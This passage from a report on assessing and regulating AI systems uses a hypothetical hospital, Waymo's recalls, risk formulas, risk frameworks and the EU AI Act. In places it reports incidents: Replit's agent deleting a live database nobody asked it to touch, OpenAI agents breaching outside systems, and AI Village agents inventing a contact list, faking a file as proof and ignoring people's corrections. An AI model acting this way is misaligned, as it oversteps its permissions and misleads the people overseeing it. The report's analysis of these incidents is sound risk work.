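The difference between kinds of system might be as large as the 54-percentage-point spread within agentic systems, so that spread doesn't show that the kind is unimportant. A company could test this by having an agent and a simple predictive alarm monitor the same training runs. If both caught the same problems, the task would matter more than the kind. OpenAI's estimates also come from work that researchers chose to delegate. As The Rundown AI notes, better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement since March, and the same choices might affect the gap between tasks.

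### Whose agency it is

When an agent deletes a database, people disagree about whether to attribute the deletion to the agent or to the people who deployed it. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, discuss better-known incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and deny that such cases show AI going rogue. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it makes sense, and so becomes responsible for it. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of events the text has set in motion. The models can't find the plot absurd, so they can't take responsibility for it. Archer and Suhendra add that giving a model tools or a body doesn't by itself change this.

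Miehling and colleagues define a more modest kind of agency, functional agency, which a system has if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A self-driving car has it, but a thermostat doesn't because it can't adapt. Functional agency comes in degrees and involves choosing means, not goals. They also argue that a whole system of agents, tools and people can have it.

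These positions are compatible. Replit's agent selected a command that nobody had asked for, which is functional agency of a sort, yet it makes little sense to hold the agent responsible. Archer and Suhendra's claim is also difficult to test. Claude stopped to ask an engineer before deploying its repair, which looks like stepping back from a plan. But they could reply that asking permission was how that plot usually continues. If they would say this about any behaviour, a hospital can't use the claim to decide which agents to leave unattended.

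The journalist Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, is more concerned with the companies. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had accessed outside databases, including government ones, Higgins argued that calling the agents "rogue" excuses the company, because nobody appeared to have restricted them. Higgins also says that AI can't take independent actions. That goes too far if "independent" means that no person chose the particular step, and the argument about blame doesn't depend on it. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite even without having told the dog to bite.

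The dispute matters for research on how AI shifts decisions, which is part of Chalmers and colleagues' agenda. In the Replit case, Replit had designed apps with a single database, SaaStr had put live data in it, and the model generated the command that deleted the data. A researcher would need to record all three, because the two human decisions made the deletion possible and the model's action distinguishes the case from a sepsis score, which can be badly wrong without deleting anything.

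### When the output is movement

A person can't approve each movement of a machine, because the machine travels while the person thinks. The distance it covers before it stops is:

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. A car at 35 miles per hour moves 15.6 metres every second. With hard braking (7 metres per second squared) and a delay of half a second, it stops in about 25 metres. If the delay were five seconds because a person had to answer a question first, it would need about 96 metres. Even a hospital robot at a slow walking pace of one metre per second would travel five metres in that time.

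The delay is more serious when a system exerts physical force. A car that travels twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy and needs four times the braking distance. The people in danger may also be bystanders. A doctor who uses an agent has some training and can refuse its suggestions, but a child crossing the road hasn't agreed to the risk and can't check the car's decisions.

The simplest remedy is an emergency stop, often a large red button with its own circuit so that it works even if the robot's main software has failed. Some stops cut the power at once, while others brake before cutting it, which is better for a heavy machine that would otherwise keep rolling. Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine and the place. A medicine robot that halts in a corridor is usually only a nuisance, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on someone, and a car may stop on a railway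 crossing.

A robotaxi has no driver, so it can't rely on someone reaching a button. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the standard that the robotaxi company Waymo applies to its cars. Under this standard, within certain areas or conditions, the system does all the driving and should handle failures and stop safely by itself.

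Remote staff can still provide remote assistance, which the NTSB defines as information or advice to a driverless vehicle, as distinct from driving it by remote control. For example, the car may stop at something it can't classify and send a question to a person, who looks at the scene and answers. The car then drives itself. Remote assistance therefore suits problems that can wait, such as a blocked lane, but can't help when a child runs into the road.

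### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven enough for a statistical comparison. Waymo reports over 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. The comparison group is an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas, and an earlier version of Waymo's data page specifies human crash rates on surface streets, meaning ordinary roads rather than motorways. All crashes count, whoever was at fault. The last two columns below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages:

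| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Waymo's crashes (approx.) | Human drivers' expected crashes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 78 | 435 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,026 |

These differences are large, and chance can't explain them. The size of the reduction in serious injuries is less certain because it rests on about three crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, even if the human rate is exactly right. People outside the car seem to benefit too. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a study of 56 million miles that found 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists.

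The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful professional driver would need a comparison with careful professionals, and the robotaxi's advantage would probably be smaller.

### The school-bus recall

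Crash rates can also miss a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had stopped for such buses and then driven on too early. Waymo's explanation is in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

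Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that release, but not before it, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would in some encounters calculate that it might be in the way, and move. A researcher who classified this physical failure only as "embodied" would miss that it began with a change to a predictive component.

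All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. A faulty software release can affect a whole fleet at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers, but a single update can also correct the fault in every car.

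Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the correction. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, which would have limited the hours when the system had authority to drive.

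The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating the incident.

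Here the car had stopped correctly, and the person assigned to help gave the wrong answer. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because a human did approve. The car might have been safer if it had treated the answer as one piece of evidence and stayed put as long as its cameras showed an extended arm. But a car that ignores its advisers can't use their help when its own classification is wrong. The NTSB relied on video of the incident, and the bus had its own cameras to record drivers who fail to stop. People outside a company can check its machines this way when the machines act in public, but they can't see a hospital's AI agent order the wrong blood test.

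### One task or many

Waymo's driving record comes from a system built for one task, so it provides little evidence about robots that run on general-purpose models. Each mile a Waymo car drives adds to the evidence about how it will drive the next. Its driving can be compared with that of human drivers and checked against written traffic laws, and stopping is usually safe when something goes wrong.

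Even driving involves rare conditions that may not occur in millions of ordinary miles. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo began that day to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles and began work on a permanent remedy. The interim restriction resembles Replit's separation of databases, since it kept the system away from the danger without first improving the system's decisions.

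A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model may get a new task whenever someone types a new instruction. Suppose a hospital wants to show that such a robot injures someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts at a task. If the robot makes n attempts and injures nobody, the highest injury rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about:

3 ÷ n

The hospital would need about 30,000 attempts without an injury for one task. For 50 unrelated tasks it would need 1.5 million, and more if an update changed the model. Similar tasks could share some of the evidence, but a robot that fetches insulin safely may not be safe helping a patient out of bed. The robots described earlier succeeded at only 60 to 80 per cent of unfamiliar jobs.

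The right way to stop also depends on the task. A robot that carries a box can halt, but one that is supporting a patient has to lower the patient first. Some machines change with experience. Miehling and colleagues give the example of advanced robotic grippers that adjust how they grasp after each success or failure, so earlier tests may no longer reflect how they behave.

Limits on speed, weight and force carry over between tasks better than test results do, because they apply whatever the model generates. A light robot that can't exceed walking pace will do less damage in a collision than a heavier, faster one, whether it is carrying towels or medicines. But a low speed is not enough if the robot can pick up a scalpel, so the hospital also has to limit what it may hold.

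## What a single risk assessment misses

Hospitals usually set limits like these in a risk assessment before they start using a system. The assessor lists what staff will use it for, estimates how likely and how harmful each failure would be, adds controls where the risk is too high, and asks a manager to approve the remaining risk.

The procedure suits the sepsis score, which has one use and two known kinds of error. The hospital can run a silent test to measure how often each error happens, and doctors can judge how serious each is.

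*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts controls by what they do. Prevention controls make a failure less likely, and recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work, for example by planting known errors to see if reviewers catch them. Foundational controls, such as logs, supply information that the rest depend on. The study doesn't prescribe a fixed set of controls, because an error that hardly matters in one deployment may be intolerable in another.

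### When nobody can list the activities

The procedure starts with a complete list of activities, and Reid and colleagues argue that no such list is possible for an agent with a broad remit. The agent can also behave differently in two runs that start from the same point. MIRA, the experimental hospital agent, had more than 85,000 options, so two choices in a row allow over 7 billion combinations.

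That number overstates the difficulty, because an assessor can list harmful outcomes instead of sequences of actions. An agent that arranges tests might order one for the wrong patient, overlook a result or disclose a record, and the full list isn't much longer. But the assessor still has to estimate how likely each outcome is without knowing which actions lead to it, and with little experience to draw on. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain the dramatic failures, while companies keep the subtler ones to themselves.

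Some routes to harm would be very hard to foresee. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, an OpenAI model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025 while helping to organise an event. It asked another model to look up the list, and that model created an empty file named as if it contained the list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. Creating a file and searching for one are both harmless, so an assessor would probably have allowed them. In a hospital, an empty file might be named "allergy check", and another agent might prescribe a drug because of it.

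Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system over many rounds, starting with a few agents with limited abilities. Such tests are expensive, since the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and testers must repeat each run because results vary.

According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until the old assessment procedure works again. A company might, for example, let its agent do nothing but extract details from submitted documents. This is often sensible, but it makes the agent nearly as limited as an ordinary predictive or generative system.

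Reid and colleagues suggest two other options. One is to approve each plan the agent produces instead of approving the agent. This could work for the follow-up agent, whose plans are short, though a doctor might approve a sensible plan based on the wrong patient's result. The other is to treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence of good work accumulates. That evidence would come from real conditions, but a new version of the model could make it out of date. Nobody can discipline an agent or hold it to account, so a person would have to remain accountable for its work.

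An assessment can also go out of date even if the hospital changes nothing. If patients start using their own AI agents to book appointments, the hospital's booking agent will deal with software that nobody at the hospital has assessed. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may overlook this because they designed their systems for human customers.

### From a number to an action

Banks have a well-developed way of combining likelihood and severity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the standard formula for a loan:

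expected loss = probability of default × share lost × amount owed

If a borrower who owes $10,000 has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 40 per cent of the money, the expected loss is $80. The credit model supplies only the 2 per cent. If that figure is wrong, there is usually time for someone to review it before the bank loses anything. An agent that moves money or edits records has its effect directly. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, therefore propose a different formula for agents:

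expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity depends on the size of the harm and on whether anyone can detect and undo it in time. Reach is how many records, accounts or dollars an action can affect.

The probability of a harmful action, like that of failure, rises with the number of steps in a task. If each step carries a risk of one in a thousand, the probability is about 5 per cent for a task of 50 steps and 9.5 per cent for one of 100. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but doubling the number of steps can at most double the probability. Even so, an assessment that approved the agent for short tasks does not cover long ones.

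Banks also hold capital, a reserve of money that covers unexpected losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. No reserve can make a leaked medical record private again. There is also no agreed way to weigh a leaked record against a wrong payment or a broken rule, so an assessor who adds them into one total makes a value judgement that readers can't see.

For irreversible harm, they prove that detecting and undoing mistakes can't replace prevention, such as removing the agent's ability to take the action. But the proof assumes that human review can't intercept an irreversible action. A doctor who must approve each letter before the agent sends it can stop a harmful one, at least while there are few enough letters to read properly.

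The difference between the credit model and the agent also depends on what the bank connects to the model. If software automatically rejects every applicant with a low score, the score takes effect as directly as an agent's action would, before anyone can review it.

### Authority and propagation

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include such connections in their formula:

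expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is how much could be lost where the failure happens, and action authority is how much the software can change on its own. Propagation is the number of later steps a failure affects before someone catches it. Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula conceptual and haven't calibrated it to data.

The formula for expected harm has no defined scale for authority. A sepsis score that only informs a nurse changes nothing by itself, so its authority is strictly 0, and the formula gives an expected harm of 0. This leaves out the harm people do by following bad advice, such as missing a case of sepsis, which can kill the patient.

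For an invented comparison, suppose the score also reorders the list of patients waiting for a nurse, without asking anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, call that an authority of 0.2. The follow-up agent can carry out all its orders without approval, so its authority is 1. Each system fails 5 per cent of the time and has an exposure of 100. A failure of the score affects one later step, and a failure of the agent affects four:

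score: 0.05 × 100 × 0.2 × 1 = 1

agent: 0.05 × 100 × 1 × 4 = 20

The agent looks 20 times as dangerous, but the hospital can change that without replacing either system:

| System | Authority | Propagation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that reorders the waiting list | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent without restrictions | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Agent with a check that catches failures after one step | 1 | 1 | 5 |
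| Agent with authority cut to 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent with both restrictions | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score that triggers a chain of automatic orders | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The restricted agent is no more dangerous than the original score, and a score that triggers orders is as dangerous as the unrestricted agent. An assessor who knew only that one system was predictive and the other agentic could therefore rank them in the wrong order. The developer would have to cut the failure rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent to bring the unrestricted agent down to 1 by improving the model alone. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the organisation that uses the system chooses its authority and propagation.

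This is a good reason to measure properties as well as name kinds, but the kinds are still useful. The formula has no term for the kind of system, so it was bound to give equal results for equal properties. The example also assumes that the failure rate and exposure are the same for each kind, but in practice they may differ. Knowing the kind also helps the assessor decide how to find the failure rate, because patients' later records reveal errors in a score but not in a drafted note.

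Multiplying averages can mislead too. Suppose that on four shifts in five the ward is fully staffed, the agent fails 2.5 per cent of the time and a failure affects two later steps. On the fifth shift the ward is short of staff and the records are incomplete. The agent then fails 15 per cent of the time, and a failure affects 12 steps before anyone notices. The averages are still 5 per cent and four steps, which give an expected harm of 20. But the harm is 5 on an ordinary shift and 180 on a bad one, so the true average is:

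0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 180 = 40

Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about attacks, which can make harmful actions more likely, delay their detection and extend their reach at once. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the figure from multiplying the averages. They chose the numbers for illustration, so 2.1 isn't an estimate for any real agent. Assessors can reduce the error by estimating the harm separately for ordinary and bad conditions.

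### How well existing frameworks cover agents

An assessor could turn to a published framework for help with agents. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compared their own list of AI risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Their company, Eticas, audits AI systems. Its auditors went through the list by hand and recorded how closely each risk corresponded to something in each framework. A category of risk counted as closely covered if at least one risk in it had an exact or close match. If the best match was broader, narrower or only related, the coverage counted as weak. Their results for five of the eight published categories were:

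| Category of risk | Frameworks with close coverage | Weak coverage | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The frameworks cover agentic risks thinly, though by this count they cover environmental impact slightly less. Three of the five frameworks that cover agentic risks closely were written specifically for agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the thin coverage to timing, since most of the other frameworks appeared before agents were in wide use.

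The count of 11 frameworks with no coverage overstates the gap. Four of them are technical standards on a single subject, such as bias or transparency, which nobody would expect to cover agents. Without them, 7 of the remaining 14 have no match. A framework can also apply to agents without mentioning them. A record-keeping requirement, for example, covers an agent's actions as well as a score.

The mapping depends on the judgement of auditors at one company, Eticas, who call it tentative and don't report how often two of them would agree. Eticas sells audits, so it benefits if existing frameworks look incomplete, an interest the paper discloses. Still, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* reports a similar gap in banking, where US supervisors' guidance on model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

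Even when a framework covers a risk, the assessor has to decide how to measure it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published test results for an early version of GPT-4 that had someone's email address in its instructions or conversation. The model never revealed the address when it was shown no examples of such disclosure, but it did so 51 per cent of the time after one example and 84 per cent after three. The average, 45 per cent, matches none of the three results. Eticas grades a system by its worst result, so this one gets the lowest grade, but an assessor who ran only the test without examples would have found no problem.

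### NIST's separate guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gradually moved from one general approach towards separate ones. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 covers AI as a whole and sets out four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI covering 12 risks, including false statements and leaks of personal data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that agentic risks match the general framework only weakly and the generative profile not at all. A version for agents has come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rather than from NIST.

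NIST's proposed security guidance makes a distinction closer to the four kinds. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for comment that outlined five "overlays", which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls, each adapted to a particular use. They would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and developers.

The proposal supports separating three of the four kinds of system for security. An attacker might corrupt the data a predictive system learns from, or hide an instruction in a document that an agent will read, and different controls prevent each attack. The proposal had no overlay for embodied systems. A hospital robot would presumably need the controls for whatever software runs it, as well as physical safety rules from another source.

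### Four axes and twelve scores

ARC combines kinds with properties. It distinguishes types of agent along four axes:

- **Function and task domain:** what the system is for, such as writing code, finding information or making payments.
- **Autonomy:** whether a person approves each action, watches and can step in, or does neither.
- **Operating environment:** where the system works, for example in office software or in a vehicle.
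- **Action authority and system reach:** what the system may do, from giving advice to completing transactions, and how many other systems it can get into.

These axes yield seven types: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision support systems, physical agents, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. The types overlap because they are defined by different features. For example, a robot that buys its own spare parts would be both a physical agent, which is defined by its environment, and a transaction agent, which is defined by its function.

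The assessor sets the level of risk by scoring the particular system, whatever its type, from 1 to 3 on up to twelve properties, including autonomy, reversibility, memory and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 puts the system in the highest of three tiers, as does the highest level of autonomy, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious risk. In ARC's illustrative scores, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but reaches the top tier because it handles regulated data, such as medical records. ARC's physical agent reaches the same tier with four 3s, for autonomy, authority, the scale of possible harm and irreversibility.

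This rule is cautious, but it makes the tiers crude. Encrypting data might do a lot to protect the decision support system and almost nothing to protect the people around a robot, yet both systems get the same tier and general controls. The hospital's medicine robot would probably share a tier with a surgical robot. An assessor should therefore keep the twelve scores as well as reporting the tier.

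Assessors could also disagree about the scores. ARC says transaction agents can carry out financial actions, and its scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. But its example transaction agent gets a 1 for authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises, and ends up in the middle tier. An assessor who followed the scale literally would put it in the top tier. ARC acknowledges that scoring is subjective.

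It also gives a group of agents working together the tier of its riskiest member, so a group of medium-risk agents counts as medium risk. But if Reid and colleagues are right that safe agents can combine into an unsafe system, the group may belong in a higher tier than any of its members.

### What separate assessments cost

Separate assessments for each kind of system create extra work when a system is a hybrid, and they can leave gaps. For the hospital agent that checks a patient's sepsis score and orders antibiotics if it is above 80, one team might complete the form for predictive systems and confirm that the score is accurate. Another might complete the form for agents and confirm that the agent can order only approved drugs. Neither form necessarily covers whether the agent has looked up the right patient's score, so someone also has to assess the connection between the two parts.

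Testing each system separately repeats work when the systems share a model. If three of the hospital's systems use the same language model, three teams may each test whether it drops the word "no" from summaries, and they may reach different conclusions because their tests differ.

The teams can also miss the risk of all three systems failing at once. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing that year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the systems fail only when a faulty update to the shared model breaks all three, the chance is 1 in 20. Each team would report 5 per cent in either case, so the hospital couldn't tell from the three reports whether it needed enough staff to replace one system or all of them.

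Buying models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than a hospital would expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

A hospital can avoid much of the duplication by testing a shared model once and giving the results to every team that uses it. Each team would then assess what its own system may do, who checks it and how far a mistake could spread. One person would also need to look across all the systems and plan what to do if the shared model fails.

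## One law for all AI, or separate rules for each kind

Hospitals can't settle all of these questions themselves, because the law determines which systems need assessment and by what criteria. The European Union has one law for all AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. China regulates several kinds of online service separately, while Singapore publishes separate guidance for traditional, generative and agentic AI. None of them uses the four-way scheme, and the European law doesn't apply the same rules to every AI system.

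### One definition, several classes

The Act has a single definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reproduce. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These outputs may influence a physical or virtual environment, so the definition can cover systems that produce a sepsis score, a drafted note, an order placed by an agent or a robot's movement. The main limit is that the system must infer, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a chart that adds a point for a fast pulse and another for a high temperature.

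A company's duties under the Act depend mostly on the system's purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about some systems that interact with people or generate content, and imposes almost no duties on most other software.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product's own rules require an outside assessment. Or its use can be on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, whether it is a small statistical model, a language model or an agent that runs the whole process. This is close to Schuett's proposal to regulate by use, except that the software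 must still qualify as AI for the law to apply.

Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk class because their role is limited. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can claim the exemption if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person makes. Systems that profile people don't qualify.

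Requiring a person's approval doesn't lower a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the law already requires oversight of high-risk systems, so having it can't exempt them. An agent that places orders alone and one that waits for a doctor's approval can therefore be in the same class, although they are one level apart on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. Autonomy matters after classification, because the Act requires oversight to match it.

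### How the Act reaches agents

The 2024 text has no category for agents. The draft guidelines cover agents by treating connected parts as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Suppose a company divides a recruitment agent into a module that extracts facts from CVs, one that ranks the applicants and one that writes to them. The first module might be exempt on its own as preparatory work, but the agent as a whole is still high-risk.

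General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers may not say what they are for. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent choosing whom to hire.

A hospital can also become a provider if it connects an ordinary office assistant to its records and uses the assistant to decide which patients need urgent tests. This changes the system's purpose, so the provider's duties pass to the hospital. The original company must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Small hospitals that build their own agents could therefore take on all of the provider's duties without much of the information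 they need to meet them.

The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission published them as a draft in May 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during negotiations. That chapter regulates models by what they can do, whereas the rest of the Act mostly regulates systems by how people use them.

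Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for the number is:

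calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 5 billion parameters, the size of Physical Intelligence's robot controller, would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach it. The presumption therefore applies to a large model that only writes text sooner than to a small one that moves a heavy robot arm. This makes sense if the concern is what the most capable models might enable, but training compute doesn't measure the danger of a collision.

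These duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out, not the duties that already applied:

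| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent, and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
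| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, everything in the table applies except the high-risk rules, which are the largest part of the Act for most systems in a hospital.

The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's annex of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Very little of the Act applies to products in Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, and each sector's own rules are supposed to impose the duties instead. For machinery, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

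With that move, the EU treats most embodied AI separately, though it sorts systems by product type rather than by whether they have a body. Surgical robots are medical devices, which stayed in Section A, so the Act's own duties apply to them but not to warehouse robots.

Medical device makers also wanted their AI requirements moved into sectoral law. According to their trade association, MedTech Europe, the Parliament supported this, but the Council's preference for keeping both sets of rules won. The question is still open. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law. This would free the devices from the high-risk duties unless the Commission later adopted specific ones. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the Parliament aims to vote on its position in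 early 2027.

A less noticed part of the amendment comes closer to separating the four kinds of AI. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess a system, that body must be competent to do so, and a new annex lists codes for areas of competence, some based on products and others on technologies. The technology codes distinguish hand-coded and search-based systems, non-generative machine learning, generative AI, and "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI".

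An assessor of the sepsis score would need the code for medical devices and the one for machine learning on structured data. The right code for the follow-up agent is less clear. It is agentic, but it runs on a language model, which the generative code already covers, and the last group is only for what the other codes miss. European lawmakers have run into the same overlap as others who have tried to sort these systems. The consequences are mild here because the codes determine who may assess a system, not what its provider must do, and the Commission can revise the list without a new law.

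### Did the broad law fail or adapt?

Critics can point to the chapter on general-purpose models as evidence of failure. The 2021 plan classified systems by their purpose, but language models have no particular purpose, so lawmakers needed a second principle within three years. A defender would answer that lawmakers kept the definition and the list of uses when they added that principle.

The episode is weak evidence for either side, because lawmakers added the chapter to a draft and didn't have to repair a law already in force. Later events are a better test. Agents became common after the Act passed, and the Commission has so far tried to cover them by interpreting the existing rules, without adding new duties. But lawmakers decided that the 2024 bans weren't clear enough about apps that make fake nude pictures, so they wrote new ones. The amending law took about eight months from proposal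 to adoption.

The single definition of AI remains, but the duties under it have become more specific. There are now separate duties for general-purpose models, a ban on one use of generative systems, and a separate regulatory route for machines. These changes don't mean the broad law has failed, but they aren't a success for uniform treatment either.

### The hospital's four systems in Europe

Suppose the imaginary hospital is in Lyon. Its systems would fall under the Act roughly as follows:

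| System | Class | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | High-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Provider: manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation, report accuracy, allow oversight. Hospital: assign trained supervisors, monitor use, keep logs | 2 August 2028 |
| Note-drafting program | Probably not high-risk if it only records the consultation | Provider: mark generated text so that software can recognise it, unless an exception applies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if already on sale |
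| Follow-up agent | High-risk if it interprets test results; probably not if it only books what a doctor has ordered | As for the sepsis score, or only telling patients who exchange messages with it that it is AI | 2 August 2028, or 2 August 2026 |
| Delivery robot | High-risk if its AI affects safety and machinery law requires outside assessment | Requirements the Commission has yet to add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

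The sepsis score is the most straightforward case. European device law generally requires an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment left AI-enabled devices in the high-risk class. Until August 2028, the score is subject to device law but not to the Act's high-risk duties.

It may be exempt from them for longer. A system already on the market before the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged version. Replacing the first version of Epic's model with the second would probably count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives providers a reason to keep an old model even when the newer one is more accurate, as Epic's was. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless,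 which may include some sold to public hospitals.

Legal duties could apply sooner to a simpler program. If the hospital's emergency department ordered its queue using software with no diagnostic function, the draft guidelines would class the software as a triage system, which is on the list of uses. The duties would start in December 2027, eight months before those for the sepsis score. A public hospital would also have to assess how the program might affect patients' fundamental rights.

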